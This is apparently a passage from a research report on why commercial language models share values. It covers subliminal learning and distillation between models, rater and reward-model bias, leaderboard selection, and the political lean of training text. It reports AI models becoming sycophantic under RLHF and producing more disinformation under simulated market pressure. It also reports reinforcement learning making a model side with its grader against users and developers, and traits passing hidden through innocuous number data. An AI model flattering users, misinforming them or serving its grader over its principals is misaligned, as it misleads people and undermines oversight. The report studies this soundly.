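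The teacher also had no consistent effect on students' scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. But the two teachers didn't differ much on those tests to begin with, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether refusal habits spread. On a test of tool use, the harm-accepting teacher's students chose harmful tools more often than the other teacher's students when the tools' names made the harm obvious, but the pattern was less consistent when the names sounded innocent.

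### Opinions carried by other tasks

An attitude to risk might be unusually easy to pass on through reasoning, because a solution to a physics problem can be careful or bold. Survey opinions are a harder test. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B as teachers, using American survey questions on which two groups disagree. The groups differed by party, education or religion. Some teachers learned mostly the first group's answers and others mostly the second's. A model's agreement score is *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂), where *n*₁ is the number of questions on which it gives the first group's majority answer and *n*₂ the number on which it gives the second's. A score of 0.5 means that it favours neither group.

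For each pair of opposed teachers, Liu and colleagues collected the teachers' answers to 5,000 questions from one of three sources, which tested common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. They fine-tuned small Llama, Qwen and Olmo models on these answers, then asked them the opinion questions. The first teacher's students agreed more with the first group than the second teacher's students did. This held for every student model, pair of groups and source of questions, and it extended to survey questions that the teachers had not seen in training.

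The answer format might explain part of this. The common-sense answers were option numbers, like the answers to the opinion questions, so a student could have learned a habit of picking certain numbers. But students also picked up the leaning from the mathematics answers, which were worked solutions in free text. Transfer was strongest for religion and weakest for the Qwen student, and it depended on how the teacher had acquired its opinions. Teachers trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning passed on the most, and those trained with supervised fine-tuning and then preference tuning passed on the least, although the teachers' own agreement scores were similar.

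Liu and colleagues also tested how well further training removes a model's existing leaning. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced opinions restored neutrality from any starting point. Preference tuning on the same data left models close to where they began, and strongly partisan models needed data with a clear majority of opposing opinions to become neutral. The models had learned these opinions directly, but if inherited opinions behave similarly, a developer that relies on preference tuning for balance could leave much of the leaning in place.

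### Subliminal learning

The training answers in both experiments were meaningful text, but Alex Cloud and colleagues had found in 2025 that traits can also pass through data unrelated to them. They called this subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls far more often than it had before fine-tuning.

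The effect is strongest when the teacher and the student start from the same base model. The mathematics helps to explain why. Suppose both start from weights θ₀, and the teacher's trait amounts to a small change δ in those weights. The change alters the teacher's outputs by roughly *J*δ, where the matrix *J* describes how outputs respond to weights. A student at θ₀ that tries to match those outputs, by reducing the squared difference, first moves its weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

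δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*δ = η‖*J*δ‖²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the outputs are about, imitating them pulls the student in the teacher's direction, and a change that makes the model love owls may come along with one that alters its numbers. A student with a different base model has its own matrix, and its weights don't correspond to the teacher's, so the guarantee disappears.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining models' internal activity. In this account, the instruction to love owls acts like a fixed direction added to the teacher's activity, and the student learns to add the same direction. Part of this direction is specific to each model, which is why transfer is weaker between different models.

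In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters passed some of this skill to a student made from the same Qwen model. The student's accuracy rose by 16.8 points in one setup and 32.5 in another. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family reached only 9.5 percent, about the same as its control's 9.3 percent, although direct training could raise its accuracy to 80.9 percent.

Transfer can also be imprecise. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teacher models a favourite colour, animal or city. In 75 percent of cases, the student's preference for some other answer rose more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher whose favourite was emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. The students shared a base model with their teachers, so even closely related models may pick up a similar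 trait instead of the same one.

### Is it an artefact of one training method?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by freezing the model's weights and training a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" limits how complicated the change can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that transfer was weak at low ranks, stronger at middle ones and weak again at high ones, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. If they were right, the effect would matter little to large developers, which have enough computing power to train every weight.

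Transfer also depended on context. One student model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, with the standard introduction "You are Qwen" in the student's prompt. The student later mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers about animals when the prompt included that introduction, but in only 12.9 percent when it didn't, not far above the untrained model's 8.9 percent.

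Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the first result to the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Nief and colleagues had used one rate for all ranks, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and declined steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student trained at rank 1 named cats as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, the fully trained student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating a small set of lists was a poor substitute for adding new ones.

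Their explanation is that a student with little data and many adjustable weights can memorise the examples, while a constrained student, or one with too many examples to memorise, has to find a simpler rule that produces them, and that rule apparently includes loving cats. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) independently obtained transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*).

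The claim that subliminal learning is only a LoRA artefact is therefore wrong. Large developers train on far more data than these experiments used, so scale may favour the effect. The objection about context still stands, because Feng and colleagues tested their student models under the same standard introduction used in training. Their results don't show that the preference would persist under a different prompt.

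Training data can also carry a trait that the student doesn't pick up. Hu and colleagues developed a method that searches for the instruction that best explains a set of training data. It recovered an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts on number lists written by Qwen teachers with a favorite animal. It often succeeded with lists from Llama teachers too, even though Llama students trained on such lists hardly changed. The Llama students began to pick up the preference when the researchers added 16 random tokens to their instructions in training and testing.

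### Transfer between unrelated models

Rival companies usually train their own base models, so transfer between unrelated models matters most here. Tang and colleagues studied transfer with small research models from the Pythia and OLMo families, varying what the teacher and the student had in common. The table gives their results for number lists. A run counts as a success if the student showed a stronger preference for the target animal than every control student did. The increase is the median rise in the probability of naming that animal, compared with a matched control, among successful runs.

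| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Typical increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models occurs by this route, but it is weak. It was much more reliable when the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. In that setup, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for identical models, and the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. However, a teacher with a preference for bears gives slightly more probability to the word "bear" wherever an animal might appear, and the student can learn this directly. In one test between two Pythia models of different sizes, removing animal names from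 the training signal nearly eliminated the transfer.

Most of what passes between unrelated models seems to depend on meaning, however faint. In research on "phantom transfer", a teacher model with a favourite country or politician answers everyday requests, and filters remove every answer that seems to allude to the favourite. Models from other families that train on the remaining answers still pick up the preference. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators attributed this to subtle traces of meaning in those answers.

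This fits *Imprinting* well. Its students had different base models from their teachers, and they were trained on prose explanations, which can be written carefully or carelessly. The persona selection model offers a possible mechanism. If models from different developers represent characters in similar ways, as Lu and colleagues found for three of them, then slightly more cautious prose would be evidence of a more cautious character for any student, whatever its weights. Tang and Yen did not test this idea, and the odd collection of divergence tokens neither supports nor rules it out.

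### From possible transfer to actual cause

Evidence that values can spread between models does not show that they did spread between the commercial ones. In nearly all the experiments here, researchers planted a trait and compared the student with an untrained model, a control student or a student whose teacher had the opposing trait. Leading commercial models already lean the same way on most questions, so if one of them trained on another's answers, its values might barely change, and the two would have been similar anyway.

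In experiments, the student also gets all its new training from one teacher, and researchers usually test it straight afterwards. A commercial model instead learns from many sources and then goes through rounds of its maker's own training, which can override an inherited attitude, as general preference tuning did for Granite. Qwen's distinctive stances on Chinese politics in *IssueBench* suggest that developers can also keep some values out or put others in.

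The known and alleged cases of distillation also could explain only part of the resemblance. The US accusations concern Chinese companies learning from American models. Such copying could help explain why DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models resemble OpenAI's, but not why OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models resemble one another. For those three companies, the case depends mainly on model-written web text and on shared labels and judges. Spread through web text has the least experimental support, and the evidence on labels comes from data that researchers selected to plant a trait.

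A shared leaning is also weak evidence that one model got it from another, because many other causes could produce it. Quirks that no customer would ask for would be stronger evidence, such as a student model that gives its teacher's name as its own, or the reported resemblance between Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Claude. The most direct test for values would be to train the same commercial model with and without a rival's answers and compare the two versions. A developer could do this, but that comparison was not part of any experiment here.

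## The case that developers select the same values independently

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar products to many of the same people. If those people reward a patient, inoffensive assistant, each company has a reason to build one even if it never sees a rival's answers. This would explain why the three companies' models resemble each other, which the known cases of distillation do not. It would also explain some of the differences between models. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, works under a different government, and Qwen's stances differ most from those of other models on Chinese politics.

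### Customers and the fear of scandal

Customers influence a model through what they pay for and which answers they approve of, and they seem to approve of flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trust and prefer models that flatter them, across different scenarios and kinds of user. Competing developers that train for satisfaction or repeat visits will therefore each tend to produce a flattering model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that users found excessively flattering. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that accounts from deployment attribute such lapses to giving short-term preference signals too much weight.

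The risk of scandal creates a different pressure, because one shocking answer can do more damage than many dull ones. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it posted racist messages. In 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour. Every other developer could learn from both episodes by reading the news. But the episodes show only that companies react to embarrassment, and they push developers in opposite political directions. Refusal rates still vary widely between developers, so a common fear of scandal has not produced a common level of caution.

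El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, put two unrelated models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, under the same simulated market pressure. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two versions of a message. Twenty simulated customers, voters or users chose between them, and the model trained on the version most of them preferred. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table shows, for that variant, the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o detected each problem before and after training.

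| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the product (sales) | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric (elections) | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour (social media) | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

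Nine of the ten comparisons show an increase, although the models had instructions to be truthful. Some increases are tiny. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about four pitches out of 1,024, and its pitches hardly sold better than before.

A shared pressure can evidently also move two models in the same direction without making them more alike. The gap between the models in populist rhetoric grew from 3.7 to 4.9 points. In social media disinformation, the gap shrank from 6.1 points to 0.7, but only because Llama's rate fell while Qwen's rose.

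The experiment's use of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to simulate the audience complicates the case for independent selection. GPT-4o-mini's choices determined what two other developers' models learned, which is transfer through labels. El and Zou partly addressed this by showing people pairs of sales pitches from Llama. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent), so the simulated customers' preferences overlapped somewhat with human preferences.

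### Human raters

Developers also pay people to compare answers. They train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and then train the language model to make answers the reward model scores highly more likely. If raters at different companies share a bias, each company's model can acquire it.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Let *p* be the probability that the model agrees before training, *r* the learned reward and β the strength of training. Let *m*₁ be the average of e^(β*r*) over agreeing answers, *m*₀ the same average over correcting answers, and *Z* the average over all answers. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of agreeing changes by

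*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*.

The sign of the effect depends on which kind of answer gets higher rewards, and strong training gives extra weight to the highest rewards. The size of the effect also depends on *p*(1 − *p*), which is close to zero when the model almost always or almost never agrees. Raters therefore have the most influence where the model previously agreed about half the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions, generated 64 answers to each that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger batches made agreement more common on those prompts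 and rarer on the rest. Reward models with different architectures gave similar rates, as would be expected if developers select the same values independently. However, public reward models are often trained on overlapping sets of ratings, so they aren't equivalent to the private reward models of separate companies.

The bias is towards whatever the user believes, and it can appear on both sides of the same political issue. It could help explain why most models in the Swedish writing study supported both a proposal and something close to its opposite. It doesn't explain why models lean left. That would require raters to prefer left-leaning answers for their own sake, but the 10,000 Americans whose ratings Schaul described preferred neutral ones.

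Explanations for why raters reward agreement are partly conjecture. Raters may find agreement kinder, or they may hold the same mistaken belief as the user. If shared mistakes contribute to this preference, Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person certainly shares the user's views.

### Public leaderboards

On leaderboards such as LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site ranks models by these votes. If the conjecture is right, these voters should reward agreement more than contractors who rate answers do. Companies care about the rankings because customers and journalists read them.

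A leaderboard can affect a model without any training on the votes. Suppose a company tests *N* versions and releases the winner. Shapira and colleagues analysed the equivalent choice among *N* answers and found that the expected level of a trait changes by

*N* · Cov(*g*, *U*^(*N*−1)),

where *g* measures the trait and *U* is the share of answers that score no higher. The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. As *N* grows, the outcome depends more and more on the traits of the very best scorers. The same arithmetic would apply to versions of a model, so two companies that each test many versions could both end up releasing a charming one.

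There is little evidence that leaderboards have shaped models' values, though they clearly affect how companies behave. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a leaderboard score from an experimental version tuned for conversation and released a different version. The case provides no evidence about political leaning. It shows that Meta wanted the score, but also that a company can score well on a leaderboard without giving its customers the same persona.

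### Written rules and copying through people

Many developers write rules for how their models should behave. These rules influence training when staff write example answers that follow them, when raters use them as instructions, and when a judge model scores answers against them. Similar rules could therefore produce similar values at each of these points.

Developers' guidelines for their models overlap. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, observes that those from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all emphasise avoiding harm and unfairness, and that none includes an instruction to honour authority or tradition. However, Hagendorff tested no models, and training doesn't always produce what the guidelines describe. In Olmo 3, for example, preference tuning undid much of the caution that the safety examples had added.

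The overlap is also the most serious problem for the independent view. Developers can read one another's published rules, and researchers take ideas with them when they change employers. "Helpful, honest and harmless", now a standard description of a good assistant, comes from Anthropic's early papers. Rating firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI have worked for several leading developers. If one company adopts another's rules, or the same people rate both companies' answers, values have been copied through people instead of through models, and the companies did not choose them independently in any ordinary sense.

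Two developers select a trait independently of each other's models if each developer's own examples, rewards and rules strengthen the trait in its model, without any text, labels or scores from the other's model. Developers that borrow rules or share raters still meet this definition, because only people passed the aims or tastes between them. They may not meet a stricter definition, which requires that each developer would have favoured the trait even if the other had never existed.

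The two kinds of human copying also differ. When developers use the same rating firm, the firm is part of their shared environment, like the dark soil that favours dark fur in separate populations of mice. Imitating another company's rulebook is closer to inheritance, because an odd emphasis in the original can be copied even if nothing in the new company's situation favours it.

Independent selection can mean only that developers didn't copy values from each other's models, or, more strictly, that they made separate judgements. The looser definition is enough to distinguish this explanation from distillation, but the stricter one matters when counting evidence. If six companies hire the same two rating firms, a preference that all six models learned from raters reflects the habits of two workforces, not six separate judgements. Developers rarely disclose who rates their models' answers,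 so outsiders can't count the separate judgements properly.

### Must a harmless and honest model lean left?

Hagendorff makes the boldest claim for independent selection, that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. If this is right, companies with these aims would produce left-leaning models even if they had no contact with each other.

The argument starts from a premise that is hard to dispute. To train a model to be harmless, developers must decide what counts as harm, so the training is never neutral.

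Hagendorff then claims that left-leaning values are better at preventing harm, citing research that associates left-leaning people with openness and reflective thinking, and left-leaning governments with lower military spending, less inequality and better public health. This is the weakest step in the argument, because averages across governments don't establish which answer to a particular question does less harm. Conservatives also have their own accounts of harm, for example to victims of crime or to unborn children, and an instruction to avoid harm doesn't specify whose account a model should use.

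Hagendorff also points out that the developers' rules cover harm and fairness but don't mention loyalty, authority or sanctity, which psychologists associate with conservative morality. But leaving loyalty out of the rules doesn't discourage it. Whether a model favors loyalty then depends on the base model and the raters.

The premise about honesty has better support. An honest model follows the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often than others do. Hagendorff cites a 2024 experiment by Fulay and colleagues in which pushing models to be more truthful on factual questions made them lean further left. But much of politics is about how to respond to the facts. A model can accept climate science and still oppose a carbon tax, and questionnaires like Smartvote ask mostly about policies.

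Finally, the argument holds only if the models' left lean comes from post-training. If base models already lean left because of the text they learned from, training for harmlessness and honesty may add little. Hagendorff cites studies that attribute the lean to post-training.

Models that don't lean left could be counterexamples to the claim that well-aligned models must. Grok is the most obvious candidate, but a poor one. It showed no clear lean in the role-play test but leaned left in the Washington Post's test. A defender of the argument could also reply that xAI cares less about harmlessness than other developers do. That reply would need a separate measurement of how harmless and honest Grok is. Otherwise, any model that didn't lean left would automatically count as badly aligned.

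OpenAI's model is harder to dismiss, because Hagendorff cites OpenAI's guidelines among others. The model usually wrote balanced texts in the Swedish study. Hagendorff regards neutrality as indifference to harm, but explaining both sides of a tax proposal isn't indifference. The model may still have an underlying lean that shows when it has to choose.

In the Swiss referendums, which forced a choice, the models agreed more with the centrist Die Mitte than with the Social Democrats. Most of the models' developers train for harmlessness and honesty, so that training doesn't necessarily make models lean left in every kind of decision. Hagendorff also concedes that developers might approximate neutrality, and that earlier studies found models leaning right on some topics.

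A weaker claim is still tenable, which is that developers' usual aims push a model to the left unless something else counteracts them. This is consistent with the left lean on abstract questions and with the decisions of Meta and xAI to work against it. Hagendorff denies that the lean is a bias, but that is a separate question about what a model ought to value.

### How training raises a trait that nobody rewards

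Hagendorff argues that the lean follows from aims that developers have chosen. Soubki and colleagues used George Price's 1970 equation describing natural selection to examine how a trait can increase without anyone choosing it.

In biology, the equation describes a population of organisms. For a model, the population is all its possible responses to a set of prompts, and a response's share of the population is its probability. Let *P* and *P*′ be a response's probabilities before and after one training step, and let *s* and *s*′ be its scores before and after the step for some trait, such as agreeing with the user. The average level of the trait before the step is *T* = E[*s*], where E means the average over responses weighted by *P*.

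Reinforcement is the factor by which the step multiplies a response's probability, ω = *P*′/*P*. Its average, E[ω], is 1, because the new probabilities also add up to 1. Weighting by ω turns an average over the old responses into an average over the new ones, so the new level of the trait is *T*′ = E[ω*s*′]. The change is

Δ*T* = E[ω*s*′] − E[*s*].

Writing *s*′ as *s* + Δ*s* gives

Δ*T* = (E[ω*s*] − E[*s*]) + E[ωΔ*s*].

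Since E[ω] = 1, the part in brackets equals E[ω*s*] − E[ω]E[*s*], which is the definition of the covariance between ω and *s*. Therefore

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ωΔ*s*].

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when training reinforces the responses that have more of the trait, for whatever reason. The other part, the transmission term, measures changes in the responses' own scores. It is zero if the score depends only on the text, because a flattering sentence is equally flattering before and after the training step. It can be nonzero for traits inside the network, where the same text can produce different internal activity after training.

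Suppose that a model's answers are correct and agree with the user 30 percent of the time, correct and disagree 20 percent, wrong and agree 10 percent, and wrong and disagree 40 percent. The model therefore agrees with the user 40 percent of the time. A training step then multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8. Agreement rises to 36 + 8 = 44 percent, although the reward did not depend on agreement. If 10 percent of answers were instead correct and agreeing and 30 percent wrong and agreeing, with half of all answers still correct, the same reward would make agreement fall.

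The formula from Shapira and colleagues is the selection term for a whole course of idealised training, in which ω = e^(β*r*)/*Z*. The equation holds for any update, so it can't be wrong about a model in the way a theory can. It identifies what to measure, but it can't predict what training will do, because calculating ω requires the model from after the step.

Soubki and colleagues first used a simulation to test whether training can select for a trait that is not itself rewarded. The simulation had 512 prompts, with 16 possible responses to each. Every response had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and could also have a trait that did not affect reward. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany high quality and rarer when it tended to accompany low quality. A trait that no response had at the start could not become more common, so this kind of selection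 depends on what the base model already produces.

They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. Except in a control version, each prompt included a suggestion from the user, such as "My guess is B." The suggestion was correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the version. The model earned a reward only for the correct answer. They ran each version three times with different random seeds, using 100 updates per run and 16 new questions per update.

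To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model 512 other questions twice each, with the user suggesting a different wrong option each time. They recorded how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it than when the user suggested the other one. A model that ignores suggestions scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

When suggestions were correct half the time, one of the three runs learned to follow almost every wrong one. When they were correct 75 or 90 percent of the time, two of the three did. The rate of following wrong suggestions stayed near zero in the control runs, which learned to answer 99 percent of the questions correctly without a suggestion, and in the runs where suggestions were correct 10 or 25 percent of the time. With four options, a suggestion that is correct 25 percent of the time is no better than a random guess, so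 following it offered no benefit.

This is a clear case of a reward for correctness producing sycophancy. Following a suggestion that is usually correct earns rewards, so training favoured it directly, as a shortcut. It therefore isn't hitchhiking in the geneticist's sense, unlike the long leaf hairs in the plant example, which didn't benefit the plant. The simulated trait fits that sense better because it never affected the reward.

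In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features of a larger model's internal activity while the model, Qwen3.5-2B, trained on school mathematics. Features that had accompanied correct answers at the start generally became stronger, those that had accompanied wrong answers generally became weaker, and unrelated ones stayed roughly the same. Most of the change happened within the first five updates, but the model's accuracy kept improving after that. Side effects of this kind may therefore appear early in training.

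### From one training run to separate companies

Soubki and colleagues did not compare companies, so applying their work to competing developers is an inference. If two companies reward similar things, and the same unintended trait accompanies high rewards in both their models, then the selection term is positive for both and the trait rises in both, without either company copying the other or wanting the trait. For example, if careful, well-informed answers happen to lean left more often than careless ones, rewarding care could produce two left-leaning models. Measuring the covariance between political leaning and reward at several companies would test this, but would require access to their private reward models.

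The Price equation, as applied here, covers selection among one model's responses, which is different from competition between models in a market. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) needed further assumptions about heredity, variation and selection to argue that competition between models would favour particular internal representations. The equation alone therefore doesn't support conclusions about market competition.

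Even when training starts from the same model, similar rewards don't guarantee similar results. In the arithmetic experiment, the three runs at each level of suggestion accuracy had the same starting model and the same reward rule. Yet at each level of 50 percent or more, one run disagreed with both of the others about whether to follow the suggestion in nearly every case where it was wrong. Three runs are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but chance clearly had a large effect, and real companies differ in much more than their random seeds.

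Tests for reward-seeking in different developers' models have also given conflicting results. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning made a model side more with whatever it believed its grader wanted, even against the wishes of users or developers. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. In a toy mathematical model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied, so the two results could both be right if Olmo's training was less varied than OpenAI's. Companies would then need similar ranges of tasks, as well as similar rewards, to produce the same side effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, which could help test such explanations.

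Models seem to drift apart without a shared reward. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the same small Qwen model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order and let it grade its own answers without any criteria. The runs ended with very different personas. Some claimed humanlike feelings, one spoke as a Party loyalist, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong describes this as a toy project and left most of the design choices untested. The 60 runs had far more in common at the start than rival companies' models do, but that shared origin did not keep their personas alike once each run graded itself.

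## The case that the shared source is human text

Models could also share values because every developer starts by training on an enormous collection of human writing, much of it from the same public websites. If that writing favours some opinions over others, models that learn to predict it will learn the imbalance too, even if they don't copy one another or serve the same customers. This is the simplest of the three explanations, and it applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as easily as to DeepSeek.

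### The political balance of training text

Few developers publish their training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the data behind three open model families: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. They chose these families because their training datasets don't overlap, so a political lean common to all three couldn't come from one shared dataset.

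They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covers both balanced political writing and text with no political content.

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio of left to right |
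|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3 example answers | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 preference pairs | Preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

In four pretraining and midtraining datasets, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. The Pile had the largest imbalance, and it dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, so chatbot-written text can't be the cause there.

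Using language models to judge political lean is awkward when their own lean is what needs explaining. On news articles that people had labelled, the two models together recognised 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, so they probably understated the imbalance. They also labelled 14 percent of the neutral articles as slanted. Well over 90 percent of the documents in each dataset are neutral, so even a much lower error rate on ordinary web pages could account for a good part of the documents counted as slanted.

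Ceron and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from web addresses, which three of the datasets record. Among documents from 94 well-known American news outlets, 80 to 86 percent came from outlets that lean left. But 74 of the 94 outlets lean left, so taking the same number of documents from each would give 79 percent. Most of the skew seems to exist in online news before any developer filters it, as one would expect if the shared source is human text.

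### From the text to the models' answers

To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues looked at eight policy areas, such as migration and environmental protection. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the dataset's stance is

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*),

which runs from −1 to +1. For example, the RefinedWeb sample has 839 documents in favour of stronger environmental protection and 217 against, which gives 622 / 1,056, or 0.59. The researchers measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voter-advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers to each by varying the wording and the instructions and sampling repeatedly.

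All the datasets leaned the same way on every issue. The stances of the four pretraining and midtraining datasets correlated at 0.96 on average, so differences in filtering changed the strength of some stances but hardly affected the overall pattern. The models' stances correlated with those of their own training data at 0.88 on average. The correlation was 0.92 between Olmo 3's base model and its main pretraining data, and 0.88 for Falcon 2. Pythia's correlation was 0.66, which is not statistically significant, because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

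These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each rests on only eight policy areas, and five of the seven comparisons behind the average involve Olmo 3. The datasets also resemble one another so closely that a model would match almost any of them. If *a* is the correlation between a model and one dataset, and *b* the correlation between that dataset and another, the model's correlation with the second dataset must be at least

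*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

The stances of Olmo's base model correlate at 0.92 with those in its training data, Dolma 3, which correlate at 0.956 with those in Falcon's training data, RefinedWeb. Given these two figures, Olmo's stances must correlate at 0.76 or more with those in RefinedWeb, regardless of what Olmo learned from Dolma 3. Ceron and colleagues did not change the text and retrain the model, which would be necessary to show that the text causes the stances.

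The three collections are also less independent than the selection of models suggests. All three draw partly on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the check for overlap compared named datasets, not individual pages, so the same page could appear in more than one collection. This possible overlap makes the agreement between the collections less surprising, but it doesn't weaken the human-text explanation, which assumes a common stock of text. The study also covers only English, so it can't show whether Chinese or Arabic text has the same lean.

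An imbalance in the training text also doesn't by itself explain a consistent opinion in the model. About 64 percent of the slanted documents in Dolma 3 lean left, so a model that reproduced this mixture would argue the conservative side about a third of the time. Always giving the most likely answer would be enough to turn that majority into a consistent opinion, but so would post-training that favours one side.

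### What post-training adds

The post-training data contain less political text than the pretraining data, but that text is skewed further left. The share of left-leaning documents is about two fifths lower in the example answers used for fine-tuning than in Dolma 3, the pretraining data, while the share of right-leaning documents is about five sixths lower. In five of the eight policy areas, the stance is significantly stronger in the example answers than in the pretraining data. The same is true of the preference pairs in three areas.

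Olmo 3's stances lean the same way at every stage of training. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the model already matches its data after pretraining. That is plausible, but the data also lean the same way at every stage, so the consistent direction is weak evidence of how much each stage contributes. Olmo is also the only one of the three families with every stage open to inspection.

Developers choose post-training data, and other models write much of it, so it is not a random sample of human writing. One common topic among the slanted fine-tuning documents has keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "harmful", which suggests that some of the political content comes from assistants' cautious replies. Developers may have selected such examples themselves or taken them from a rival's model, so the extra skew is compatible with both of the other explanations, selection and transfer.

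Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, showed how much fine-tuning can change the stances a model expresses. They fine-tuned the same Llama and Qwen base models on either WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic practical tasks with model-written answers. They then asked the models 550 questions on contested subjects, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

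Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat raised its average probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca instead raised that probability by only one point, but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 15. The two versions ended with different stances even though they were pretrained on the same human text. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat produced neutrality because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers and refusals. If so, the Llama model acquired this tendency from another developer's model.

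Later preference tuning on a standard dataset usually had little effect, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. The effect was larger when the researchers built a dataset in which those values differed. The overall lean of a preference dataset therefore matters less than the difference in lean between its preferred and rejected answers, which Ceron and colleagues did not measure.

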